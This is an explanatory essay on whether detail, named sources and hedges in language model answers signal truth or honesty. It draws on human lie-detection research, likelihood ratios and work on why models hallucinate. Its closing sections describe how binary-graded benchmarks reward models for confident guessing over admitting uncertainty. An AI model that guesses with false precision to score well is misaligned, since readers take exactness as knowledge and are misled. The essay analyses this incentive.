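# Detail and admitted uncertainty as signs of honesty in language model outputs

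## What detail and admitted uncertainty are meant to signal

People use large language models, which are computer programs that write text in response to text, mostly through chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. They use them to answer factual questions, summarise documents and, increasingly, carry out long tasks and report on the work. Readers can seldom check everything in an answer, so they judge it partly by how it is written. They tend to take detail as a sign of knowledge and admitted gaps as a sign of candour. They bring these habits from dealing with other people, where research on testimony gives them limited support. Whether the habits are useful for judging text from a language model is a separate question.

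An invented example will serve. A user asks a chatbot about an old road bridge and gets this reply:

> The bridge opened on 12 March 1931 and cost £412,000, according to the county surveyor's annual report for that year. I am not certain whether the figure includes the approach roads.

The figure, the source and the admission should each affect the reader's belief differently. A sum like £412,000 looks copied from a record, since a person who was guessing would more naturally say "about £400,000". It is also easier to get wrong, because it is false if the true sum is even slightly different. A reader could settle the matter by looking up the surveyor's report. Until somebody does, its title is only more text, and the model may have made it up along with the figure. "I am not certain" should lower belief only about the approach roads. In practice it may well raise belief in everything else,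 because a reader is apt to reason that a writer so careful about the approach roads would have mentioned any doubt about the date. That inference holds only if admissions of uncertainty tend to appear where the model's output is wrong.

### Accuracy and honesty

A statement is accurate if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) has an example of each without the other. In one, George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and he is honest but mistaken. The other is from Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", in which Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner of the Fascists in the Spanish Civil War, has to tell his guards where his comrade Ramon Gris is. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, so he tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery, where Gris happens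 to be. Although his statement is true, it is a lie under the traditional definition because he believes it is false.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, applied the distinction to AI systems and put it in logical form, with "truthful" as their word for a system whose statements are accurate. For every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
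- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

If a system is honest and its beliefs are true, its statements will be true. Honesty alone isn't enough, because it only requires the system's statements to match its beliefs, which may be false. A sign of honesty is therefore evidence of truth only to the extent that the system's beliefs are true.

Researchers use these terms differently. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models will contradict their own beliefs under pressure, defines honesty in the same way but uses "accuracy" only for whether a model's *beliefs* match the facts. It also counts a statement as a lie only if the speaker intends someone to accept it as true. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) drops that condition, so a model that names Toronto as the capital of France because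 the user asked for a wrong answer has lied without deceiving anybody. Under both definitions, a genuine error is not a lie.

All of this assumes that a language model has beliefs, which is debatable. Ren and colleagues use a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood, provided that the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. Researchers have several tests for this, but Wang and colleagues concede that a model may give different answers in different contexts without any of them being its "real" belief, and none of the tests removes that difficulty.

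### Specificity, verifiable detail and hedges

Specificity is how narrowly a statement picks out a fact. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, take this almost literally. The claim that Alan Turing was born in London cuts the people it could describe from everyone down to those born in London, and the smaller the set that remains, the more information the claim carries. For dates, Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, use the width of the interval that an answer leaves open. They start from a span of 1,000 years and score an answer that leaves *w* years open as

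log(1,000 / *w*) ÷ log(1,000 / (1/365)),

so that an answer exact to the day scores 1. By this formula "12 March 1931" scores 1, "1931" about 0.54 and "the 1930s" about 0.36.

A wrong date can be just as specific as the right one. A specific answer is also never more likely to be true than a vaguer answer that includes it, since anyone who has the day right also has the decade right, but someone can have the right decade and the wrong day. So if specificity is a sign of truth, it must be because sources that know the facts give details more often than sources that don't. People may behave this way even if language models don't.

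A verifiable detail is something another person could check against a record, a witness or a source. The idea comes from research on lying. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* contrasts a suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen during a burglary with one who says she was on the number 25 bus. According to *Verbal Lie Detection*, a detail is verifiable if it describes something a person did with or in front of named people, something a camera recorded, or something that left a trace, such as a phone call or a receipt. A detail can be specific without being verifiable. "I was alone in the kitchen from 9.14 to 9.52" is very exact but almost impossible to check. Vague claims can also be easy to check, such as "the bridge is in Wales".

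A hedge, which some papers call an "epistemic marker", is a word or phrase that expresses uncertainty, such as "probably" or "I am not sure". *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) distinguishes approximators, such as "about", which loosen the content of a claim, from plausibility shields, such as "I think", which weaken the speaker's commitment to a claim without changing its content. It also describes evidential markers, which name the source of the information and can convey either certainty or doubt. "According to the county surveyor's annual report" is an evidential marker. It makes the figure more credible if the reader trusts surveyors, and it also shifts some of the responsibility for the figure to the surveyor.

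Hedges often don't show which part of a claim is uncertain. Goren and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on 24 July 1897. A model might be confident about everything except the day, but putting "I think" at the front would not tell the reader that. Ellinger and Groh make the same point about "probably March 10, 1879", where the doubt could concern the day, the month or the year. A model that answered just "1879" would show the limit of its knowledge without hedging. Counting hedges therefore misses answers that express caution by being less specific.

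### What a signal is worth

Signal validity is how well a signal's presence separates true statements from false ones, or honest statements from dishonest ones. It can be measured with the likelihood ratio, a tool from medicine. *Likelihood ratios* defines this ratio as the probability of a test result in patients who have the disorder divided by its probability in people who do not. For statements, it is the share of true statements that contain the signal divided by the share of false statements that do. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* explains that one revises a belief by multiplying the odds before the test by the ratio to get the odds after it.

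Suppose that 70% of a model's reports are true. Of 1,000 reports, 700 are then true and 300 false, so the odds that any one of them is true are 7 to 3. Suppose also that the signal is a named source, which appears in 60% of the true reports and 40% of the false ones. Then 420 true reports and 120 false ones name a source, so a report that names one has about a 78% chance of being true (420 out of 540). The formula gives the same result, since 7/3 times 1.5 gives odds of 3.5 to 1. The table adds two other cases, in which only the share of false reports that name a source changes.

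| Signal in true reports | Signal in false reports | Likelihood ratio | Belief if the signal is present | Belief if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 78% | 61% |
| 60% | 60% | 1.0 | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 75% | 0.8 | 65% | 79% |

If 60% of true reports and 60% of false ones include a named source, the reader learns nothing from its presence, however impressive the source looks. If the figure for false reports is 75%, a named source is a mild reason for doubt. The true reports are the same in every case, so nobody can establish a signal's worth without checking how often it occurs in bad answers as well as good ones.

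A likelihood ratio of 1.5 is weak by medical standards. In the case study in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, a positive result has a ratio of 10.3, which would raise a belief from 70% to 96%.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of several forms of error in language models, found that the models hedged 11.1% of their correct answers and 24.7% of their wrong ones, which gives a hedge a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. A hedge should lower belief in the claim it qualifies, and hedged answers were in fact wrong more often, 64.0% of the time against 40.2% for the others. But the absence of a hedge was only slightly more common in correct answers (88.9%) than in wrong ones (75.3%), a ratio of about 1.2. If these figures are typical, a reader of the bridge answer who trusts the opening date because the model expressed no doubt about it is relying on very weak evidence.

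Likelihood ratios appeal to doctors in large part because they do not depend on how common a disorder is. They do depend on the test, however, and this strains the comparison with medicine. Because of how developers make language models, a model's wording can change with what people reward, whereas patients' preferences do not change a blood test.

### Training and sampling

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they run the program over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns high probability to similar text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, a base model, as an approximation to the distribution of language in that text, meaning which strings of words occur and how often. In post-training, developers refine the base model to answer questions and follow instructions. Much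 of this consists of having the model produce answers, having people or other programs grade them, and adjusting the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. A grader who reads only the finished answer grades its wording and tone along with its content.

Given a prompt, the finished model assigns probabilities to many possible responses, and the program draws one of them, a step called sampling. The same question can therefore get different answers on different occasions. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model whose developer has published it for anyone to run, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts in May 2025 produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Such plausible but false statements are usually called hallucinations. Each reply was a precise date with no hedge, so a user who asked only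 once could not have distinguished it from a date that the model reliably gets right.

Repeated sampling can show the difference. Ellinger and Groh drew 20 responses to each question at temperature 1, which uses the model's own probabilities without sharpening or flattening them, and looked for the most specific value on which at least 16 of the 20 agreed. In their example of Einstein's date of birth, the responses give different days and months but always the year 1879. Such agreement is the usual estimate of a model's intrinsic confidence, meaning how sure it is of a statement. Ellinger and Groh distinguish confidence from correctness, since a model that learned a false association in training may repeat it every time.

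### Truth and belief as separate questions

A detail or hedge may indicate that a statement is true, that the model believes it, or both. A separate likelihood ratio measures each, and the two ratios can differ. The ratio for truth compares how often the signal appears in true statements with how often it appears in false ones. The ratio for belief makes the same comparison between statements that match what the model believes and statements that contradict it.

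Suppose a misprint in the training text has taught a model that the bridge cost £412,000, when it actually cost £214,000. The model gives the wrong figure in every sample, to the pound and without a hedge. This precision accurately reflects the model's belief, but it is no evidence that the figure is correct. Now suppose post-training has taught a model to add "I am not certain" to every answer about construction costs, a subject on which models often err. The phrase would then appear more often with false statements than with true ones, so it would help a reader judge which statements to doubt. But it wouldn't reflect the model's own uncertainty, because it would appear just as often when the model's samples all agreed as when they differed.

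Researchers can check whether a statement is true with an answer key, but to check whether the model believes it, they need to know what the model assesses as true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, calls it dishonest for a system to state something "believed" false, and incompetent to state a falsehood that it assesses as true. The agenda applies this distinction only where researchers can determine what the system assesses as true, and regards honesty as operationally undefined where they cannot. A study that compares details or hedges only with an answer key can therefore establish whether they are signs of accuracy, but not whether they are signs of honesty.

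## Why these signals work, weakly, for human testimony

Psychologists who study lying control whether speakers are honest by asking some participants to describe a real experience truthfully and others to lie about one. They then compare the statements, and usually find that truth tellers give more detail. The three main explanations are reality monitoring, criteria-based content analysis and the verifiability approach, each of which depends on a different fact about human speakers.

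Researchers report the size of the difference as *d* or *g*, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups (*g* includes a correction for small samples). Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, convert this into a rate of correct judgements with the formula

accuracy = Φ(*g* / 2),

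where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and half of the statements are true. An effect of 0.5 corresponds to about 60% correct, when guessing would give 50%. A judge who accepts every statement that scores above the midpoint between the two averages would then accept about 60% of the true statements and 40% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

### Reality monitoring

In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye argued that memories of real events differ from memories of imagined ones. Someone who was at an event perceived it through her senses, so her memory should include sights, sounds and smells, as well as where things were and the order in which they happened. Someone who only imagined it should remember more of her own thinking. *Verbal Lie Detection* gives the example "I must have had my coat on, as it was very cold that night", where the speaker infers that she wore a coat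 rather than remembering it. Lie researchers applied the theory by assuming that a liar describes something she has only imagined.

*Reality Monitoring* (Gancedo, Fariña and colleagues, 2021) combined 40 studies that used reality monitoring criteria. According to *Verbal Lie Detection*, truth tellers scored higher than liars on the full set of criteria (*d* = 0.55). Each criterion alone showed a smaller difference, from 0.25 for spatial details to 0.51 for time details.

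The theory does not fully explain lying. *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* (Nahari and Nisin, 2019) points out that it concerns where memories come from and does not account for an intention to deceive. Someone with a false memory believes it and has no reason to embellish, whereas a liar may add invented sights and sounds because she knows they are convincing.

Liars also give less detail even when they have nothing to invent. *Verbal Lie Detection* describes an experiment in which truth tellers and liars went on the same mission, and the liars had to lie only about its purpose. The interviewer never asked about the purpose, so the liars could have truthfully described everything they did, but they still gave fewer details. In another experiment, liars had to leave out one part of a mission and report the rest truthfully. They gave fewer details than truth tellers even about the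 rest. The liars in both experiments had the same kind of memories as the truth tellers, so missing memories cannot explain the difference. The second experiment linked the difference to a deliberate strategy of keeping the story simple, which leaves a liar with less to remember and gives an investigator fewer leads.

### Criteria-based content analysis

Criteria-based content analysis grew out of trials for sexual offences against children, where a court often had only the child's word against the defendant's. The German scholars Günter Köhnken and Max Steller published the standard list of 19 criteria in English in the late 1980s. An expert looks for each criterion in a written statement, and each one found counts in favour of the statement's truth. The list is based on the idea that accounts of real experiences have richer content than invented ones, which *The Strategic Meaning of CBCA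 Criteria From the Perspective of Deceivers* calls the Undeutsch hypothesis.

The first 13 criteria are things that a liar should find hard to make up, such as the total amount of detail, references to particular places and times, and unexpected complications. The rest are things that a liar could easily say but would avoid for fear of sounding suspicious, such as correcting herself unprompted, raising doubts about her own testimony or admitting that she can't remember something ("I don't remember what he was wearing"). Admitting a gap in memory is a sign of honesty only because liars think it looks bad, so a liar who learned that it counts in her favour could do it as often as she liked.

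*Verbal Lie Detection* reports two meta-analyses in which truth tellers had higher total scores than liars. The difference was larger in the 22 studies of children (*d* = 0.78) than in the 39 studies of adults (*d* = 0.55). Detail contributes much more to these totals than admitted gaps do. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* (Vrij, Fisher and Leal, 2022) describes total detail as apparently the most diagnostic cue. Admitted lack of memory is one of the criteria that liars avoid for fear of sounding suspicious. In adults, these criteria had an average effect of only 0.13, compared with 0.29 for the criteria that are hard to invent. An effect of 0.13 corresponds to about 53% correct judgments. The average may conceal differences between criteria, but it gives little reason to treat an admitted gap as more than a faint sign of honesty.

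Researchers disagree about whether expressions of uncertainty point towards truth or towards lying. In reality monitoring, the sentence about the coat counts against the speaker, although Vrij and colleagues note that this criterion does not separate liars from truth tellers. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) lists "possibly", "maybe" and "I think" among the expressions that earlier work associated with deception. Vrij and colleagues also discuss excuses for saying little, such as the claim that a bungee jump was over too quickly to describe, which liars appear to use more often than truth tellers. Researchers count "I don't remember" as a sign of truth and "there isn't much to tell" as a sign of deceit, although both concede that an account is incomplete.

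In real cases, experts compare a statement with the kind they would expect from this person about this event, given the person's age, abilities and way of telling stories. They do not simply add up the criteria, and there is no cut-off score, as *Proposing immersive virtual reality scenarios for validating verbal content analysis methods* explains. Older children score higher than younger ones, and a good interviewer draws out more detail than a poor one. Some children have scored higher on their invented accounts than on their true ones, according to *The Strategic Meaning of CBCA Criteria From the Perspective of Deceivers*. The amount of detail in a statement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing roughly how much the speaker normally gives.

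### The verifiability approach

The verifiability approach starts from what Nahari and Nisin call the liars' dilemma. People tend to believe detailed accounts, so a liar has a reason to give details, but an investigator may check them and catch her. A liar can respond by giving details that nobody can check. She might describe what she heard and felt without saying where or when, since an investigator would need to know the place and time to check them. She might also mention "a friend" without a name, which leaves her some freedom to decide later who the friend was.

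Two meta-analyses support the main prediction. Palena and Caso (2021), in *The Verifiability Approach*, found that truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars (*g* = 0.42). *Verbal Lie Detection* reports that this figure comes from 14 studies, while Palena and Caso report 20 comparisons covering 1,532 people. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) found an effect of *d* = 0.49 across 28 comparisons (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.74). The effect was larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi and smaller when participants had an incentive to appear credible. The smaller effect with an incentive is worrying because liars outside the laboratory nearly always have one.

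Neither analysis found that liars give more *uncheckable* details than truth tellers. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* treats this as a failed prediction of the theory, since liars who want to seem detailed should pad their stories. Vrij and colleagues say the approach predicts no such difference. But Nahari and Nisin describe liars as inflating their accounts with false details that nobody can verify.

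The effect rises to *g* = 0.80 when the interviewer asks people to include checkable details. Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci (2026), in *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, tested this on 410 people in Italy, who had to email a doctor asking for a COVID-19 sick-leave certificate. Half said they had had the disease. The other half said they had not, and had to make up their symptoms and circumstances. The researchers told roughly half of each group that someone might verify the details. The table gives the average numbers of details.

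| Group | All details | Checkable details | Checkable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no warning | 19.0 | 4.7 | 27% |
| Feigning, no warning | 9.1 | 2.4 | 28% |
| Honest, warned | 25.3 | 11.0 | 48% |
| Feigning, warned | 14.9 | 2.3 | 18% |

Without a warning, feigners wrote about half as many details as honest people, but the same share of their details was checkable. Honest people who were warned gave more than twice as many checkable details as those who weren't. Warned feigners gave about six more details than unwarned feigners, but no more checkable ones, much as the liars' dilemma would suggest.

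These results probably overstate how well the method works. Nobody verified the details, and people who had never been ill had no test result or prescription of their own to mention. Ribatti and colleagues also cite earlier work on feigned symptoms in which people who knew about the checks made up checkable details and wrote longer statements than truth tellers. A warning about checks may do little to restrain a liar who doubts anyone will carry them out.

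Comparing a statement with evidence detects lies better than judging how checkable the statement looks. In a technique called the strategic use of evidence, an interviewer lets a suspect describe her movements before gradually revealing the evidence, such as camera footage of her at a railway station. Liars tend to avoid mentioning the station or deny being there, so they contradict the evidence more often than truth tellers do. A meta-analysis of eight studies put this effect at *d* = 1.06, although *Verbal Lie Detection* cautions that researchers design such experiments around the evidence, which may partly explain the large effect.

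The next table summarizes these effects. The last two columns are calculated with the formula above and the midpoint rule, so they are rough estimates of how useful each signal is by itself.

| Signal in adults' statements | Studies | Effect | Correct judgements | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reality monitoring criteria | 40 | 0.55 | 61% | 1.6 |
| All 19 content criteria | 39 | 0.55 | 61% | 1.6 |
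| Average of the criteria that include admitted lack of memory | 39 | 0.13 | 53% | 1.1 |
| Checkable details | 14 | 0.42 | 58% | 1.4 |
| Checkable details, when the interviewer asks for them | some of the 14 | 0.80 | 66% | 1.9 |
| Agreement with evidence the interviewer holds | 8 | 1.06 | 70% | 2.4 |

### Eyewitness confidence

Research on eyewitnesses is about accuracy rather than honesty. A witness who picks the wrong man from a line-up usually believes she has picked the right one, so researchers study whether witnesses' stated confidence predicts their accuracy. Many psychologists used to think it was a poor predictor. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, Wixted and Wells (2017) attributed this view to badly run line-ups. In mock-crime experiments and police field studies that followed good procedures, they found a strong relation between adults'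 confidence and their accuracy, and highly confident witnesses were very often right.

The conditions are strict. The line-up must contain only one suspect, who must not stand out from the others. The officer who runs it must not know which person is the suspect, and must tell the witness that the culprit may not be there. The witness must state her confidence immediately, at the first test of her memory. By the trial, she may have seen the defendant's photograph several times, or heard from the police that she chose correctly. Either can make her more confident without making her more accurate.

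Critics have questioned how far courts can rely on these findings. Sauer, Palmer and Brewer (2019), in *Pitfalls in Using Eyewitness Confidence to Diagnose the Accuracy of an Individual Identification Decision*, warned against applying results from groups of witnesses to a single witness. Researchers also disagree about witnesses who saw the culprit from far away or in bad light. Wixted and Wells argued that such witnesses mostly know their view was poor and are less confident as a result, so high confidence remains a good sign of accuracy. But Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi (2021), in *Estimator Variables Can Matter Even for High-Confidence Lineup Identifications Made Under Pristine Conditions*, found that poor viewing conditions can make even highly confident witnesses less accurate in a well-run line-up.

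### Failed replications and partly true stories

The evidence that liars give less detail is less secure than the meta-analyses suggest. *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment* (Kleinberg, Warmelink and colleagues, 2018) repeated an experiment in which ferry passengers told the truth or lied about their plans for the day. In the original, with 84 passengers between Portsmouth and Caen, truth tellers mentioned specific times, such as "half past seven", more often than liars did (*d* = 0.54). The replication, with 79 passengers on a Dutch ferry, found no significant difference (*d* = −0.14, 95% confidence interval −0.59 to 0.30), and liars gave more spatial details than truth tellers. The sample was slightly too small to rule out a real effect, but the results were 3.6 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one.

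The passengers were describing plans, so even the honest ones had no memory of the events they described. People stating opinions have no event to remember either. *All mouth and trousers?* concludes that the quantity of detail is a stronger sign of truth in accounts of past activities than in statements of opinion, because people can easily repeat an opinion they have heard and investigators can't easily check it. Velutharambath and colleagues asked people to argue in writing for given statements. They counted an argument as deceptive if it contradicted what its writer reported believing, whether or not the statement was true, so their definition is close to dishonesty rather than inaccuracy. The verbal cues that earlier studies had linked to lying had almost no relation to deception in these arguments, in German or in English, and computer classifiers did little better than chance. The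 arguments didn't depend on remembering an event, so the lack of such a memory couldn't give a deceptive writer away.

Liars can also borrow real memories. In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) had 1,042 people write a true account of a personal experience, such as missing a deadline at work, and a deceptive version that would bring them some advantage. The participants then marked the lies in their own text. The typical deceptive version was about two-thirds true, and most of its lies drew on the writer's past experience. A language model trained on the statements could tell true versions from deceptive ones 64% of the time. Much of the detail in such a story may be genuine, and a reader who finds the true parts convincing has no easy way to tell which parts are false.

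### Judging a single statement

An average difference between liars and truth tellers does not let an investigator reliably judge a single statement. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* illustrates this with a favourable estimate of how well criteria-based content analysis works. If experts set the standard high enough to catch 95% of lies, they would also reject 75% of true statements. A statement that passed would be fairly trustworthy, because true statements would be five times as likely to pass as lies (25% versus 5%). If the experts instead set the standard to reject only 1% of true statements, they would catch fewer than 9% of lies.

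The usual estimate that people using the method are right about 70% of the time is also in doubt. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* cites an analysis which found that researchers had mistaken the best separation statistics could achieve for the accuracy of human judges, and puts the corrected figure at about 58%. Experiments may also make the task artificially easy, because participants who judge many statements in a row learn how long or detailed a typical one is, while an investigator with one statement has nothing to compare it with.

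Vrij and colleagues, who are among the main defenders of verbal lie detection, consider total detail unsuitable for practical use. An interviewer cannot count every detail while somebody is talking, and often has no time or money for a transcript. More seriously, a liar who knows that investigators look for detail can provide more of it. Vrij and colleagues recommend that interviewers instead look for complications, such as a speaker's remark that she missed her friend at first because he was at another entrance, and verifiable sources, such as a named companion. An interviewer can count both during a conversation. A third sign is plausibility, or how likely it is that events happened as the speaker says. Plausibility ratings are subjective, but the number of complications and verifiable sources explained almost 40% of the variation in them across five datasets.

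They also argue that such signs are harder to fake. In one experiment, liars who knew that complications count as a sign of truth still produced fewer of them than truth tellers did. In another, telling people that the investigator wanted checkable details widened the gap between liars and truth tellers, because truth tellers had more such details to add. Complications and checkable details are better grounds for trust than a count of all details, but much of the research comes from a few laboratories. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* notes that the researchers who devised the verifiability approach co-authored many of the studies with the largest effects, and that nobody had yet shown that it works in real investigations.

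More computing power has not removed the difficulty of detecting lies. Loconte and colleagues combined results from 3,653 computer models, covering 97 datasets and 25 years of research, and found an average accuracy of 74.4% where half of the statements were true. They put manual content analysis at 70%, above the figure that the critics accept, and conclude that all verbal methods seem to reach at most about 70 to 75%. Large language models did no better than simpler statistical models. The 74.4% average may be too high, because accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points when researchers tested a model on a dataset other than the one they had trained it on. Only about 12% of the reports used statements that could be fully verified.

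Loconte and colleagues still regard computer models as the best available way to detect lies, since people who rely on their own judgement often do no better than chance. They attribute the models' limited accuracy partly to poor data and think larger, more varied collections of statements might improve it. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* is more cautious and advises investigators to look for contradictions between a statement and independent evidence, or between two statements by the same person.

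### What the accounts assume about the speaker

All of these findings come from people, and each explanation depends on something about the speaker that a language model may lack:

- A memory trace. Reality monitoring assumes that a truthful speaker perceived the event and that her memory preserves what she saw and heard, while a liar has only imagined it.
- Mental effort. Criteria-based content analysis assumes that inventing a rich and coherent story is difficult, so that liars produce fewer details and complications than people who are remembering.
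- Fear of being checked. The verifiability approach assumes that a liar expects someone to look into her claims, knows which details would expose her and has something to lose if they do.
- Awareness of gaps. Stated confidence is useful only if a witness can tell how well she remembers something. Admitted lack of memory requires that awareness too, along with a willingness to reveal the gap that liars do not share.

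## How a trained model comes to give details and express doubt

A language model gives details and expresses doubt because of its training. Pretraining fits the model to writing that is full of exact dates, names and sums, and post-training then rewards some kinds of answer over others. A person, by contrast, gives details because she remembers them or has made them up, and expresses doubt because she has noticed a gap or wants to seem careful.

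### Why pretraining produces false specifics

Developers usually measure how badly a model fits its training text by cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over the text, where p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to a passage x. If the model assigns almost no probability to a passage that appears in the text, that passage adds a very large penalty, so the model does best by spreading its probability over everything that might plausibly come next.

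A model learns from the many obituaries and biographies in its training text that a day and month follow "She was born on". If the sentence is about an obscure woman, that text may not indicate which day. The model then gives each date a small probability, and it gives very little to an admission of ignorance, because people who write such sentences usually know the date. Sampling picks one of the dates, which is stated exactly as a known fact would be but has about a one in 365 chance of being right.

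Longer answers can go wrong in the same way. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three plausible titles and attributed them to Carnegie Mellon in 2002, Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007. None gave the correct title or year (2001), both of which could have been checked in a library catalogue.

A language model can make errors even when the question contains the answer. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives text in chunks called tokens (here D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. A better model can solve a counting problem, but it still cannot work out a stranger's birthday that its training text never mentioned.

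### The floor set by facts seen once

Kalai and colleagues turn this observation into a lower bound on errors. They compare writing a statement with the simpler task of marking a finished statement as valid or invalid. Imagine a test in which half of the statements come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are plausible errors chosen at random. The model's own probabilities do the marking. A statement passes if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The bound is

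err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ.

Here err is the share of errors in what the model writes, err_iiv ("is it valid?") is the share of test statements marked wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the training text that passes and the share of the model's own output that passes.

The factor of 2 comes from counting both kinds of marking mistake: errors that pass and valid statements that fail. An error that passes has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's output but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so such errors are at least twice as common in the output. A valid statement fails when the model gives it too little probability. A calibrated model must have put the missing probability on other statements that fail, and nearly all of those are errors, because there are far more errors than valid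 statements. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and only two acceptable replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%.

A method of Alan Turing's for estimating what a sample has missed can be used to estimate how many facts are impossible to learn from the training text. If a fifth of the sightings in a naturalist's notebook are of species that appear there only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about a fifth. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about a fifth of birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the text never gives. A model that imitates the text will answer most of these questions with a date, and the date will almost always be wrong. The facts that appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing, so a model that memorised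 all of them would still have the same minimum error rate.

In the formal version, sr is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the text (the "singleton rate") and N is the number of examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ.

With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, a well-calibrated model would get at least 18% of such questions wrong. With one million examples, this lower bound drops to about 8%, so it is only useful for large bodies of text. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can reduce its error rate to roughly the singleton rate, so the lower bound is close to the best such a model could achieve.

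The proof ignores mistakes in real training text and questions unlike anything in that text. Both should add errors, so leaving them out makes the bound conservative. The assumption that each answer is random and unrelated to the others is more questionable. Birthdays come close to this, but the cost of a bridge depends on its length, material and decade, and a model can use such patterns to make a reasonable guess. The birthday bound therefore does not apply to facts that are partly predictable. The theory also counts a long answer with one false detail as an error, just like an answer that is entirely false.

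Calibration is the most important assumption, and there is good reason to expect it after pretraining. If the model gave systematically too much or too little probability to the statements that pass, simply rescaling those probabilities would reduce the cross-entropy, which training is designed to minimize. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. The floor therefore applies to base models, which few people use directly.

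For the same reason, the theorem does not show that hallucinations are inevitable, although others have claimed they are. A program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would imitate human writing poorly. Kalai and colleagues also reject the idea that hallucinations will disappear as accuracy improves, because some questions are unanswerable regardless of a model's size or how well it searches or reasons. A model can avoid error on such questions only by abstaining.

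### How grading discourages admitted uncertainty

Post-training could teach models to abstain, but according to Kalai and colleagues it often doesn't, because the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so abstaining never earns more than guessing. A model with a 20% chance of being right can expect 0.2 points from a guess and 0 from abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, used a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions might still have placed "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. In several tests a language model grades the answers, so a confident wrong answer may occasionally earn the point.

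The same rule favours unnecessary detail. If the correct answer is "30 September", a test gives no credit for "sometime in autumn", even if that is all the model can reliably produce. A full date earns a point if it is right and carries no penalty if it is wrong. Binary grading thus encourages models to be specific and discourages hedging, which can mislead readers who take exactness as a sign of knowledge.

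A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *k* points and the chance of being right is *c*, the expected score for answering is

*c* − *k*(1 − *c*),

which is above zero only if *c* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*). With a penalty of 3, a 20% guess has an expected score of 0.2 − 2.4 = −2.2, and answering pays only above 75% confidence. The table gives the expected score for an answer under four scoring rules; "I don't know" always scores 0.

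| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Answering pays above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Two models with identical knowledge could therefore admit uncertainty at very different rates if their developers optimised them under different scoring rules. The value of the signal to a reader would also differ. Suppose a model's confidence over 1,000 questions is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it is right as often as its confidence implies, and it hedges every answer below a confidence threshold instead of withholding it. With a threshold of 50%, 375 of the 500 unhedged answers are right, which gives the absence of a hedge a likelihood ratio of 3. With a threshold of 75%, about 219 of the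 250 unhedged answers are right, and the ratio rises to 7. If the scoring rule doesn't penalise wrong answers, the model never hedges, so the absence of a hedge gives the reader no information.

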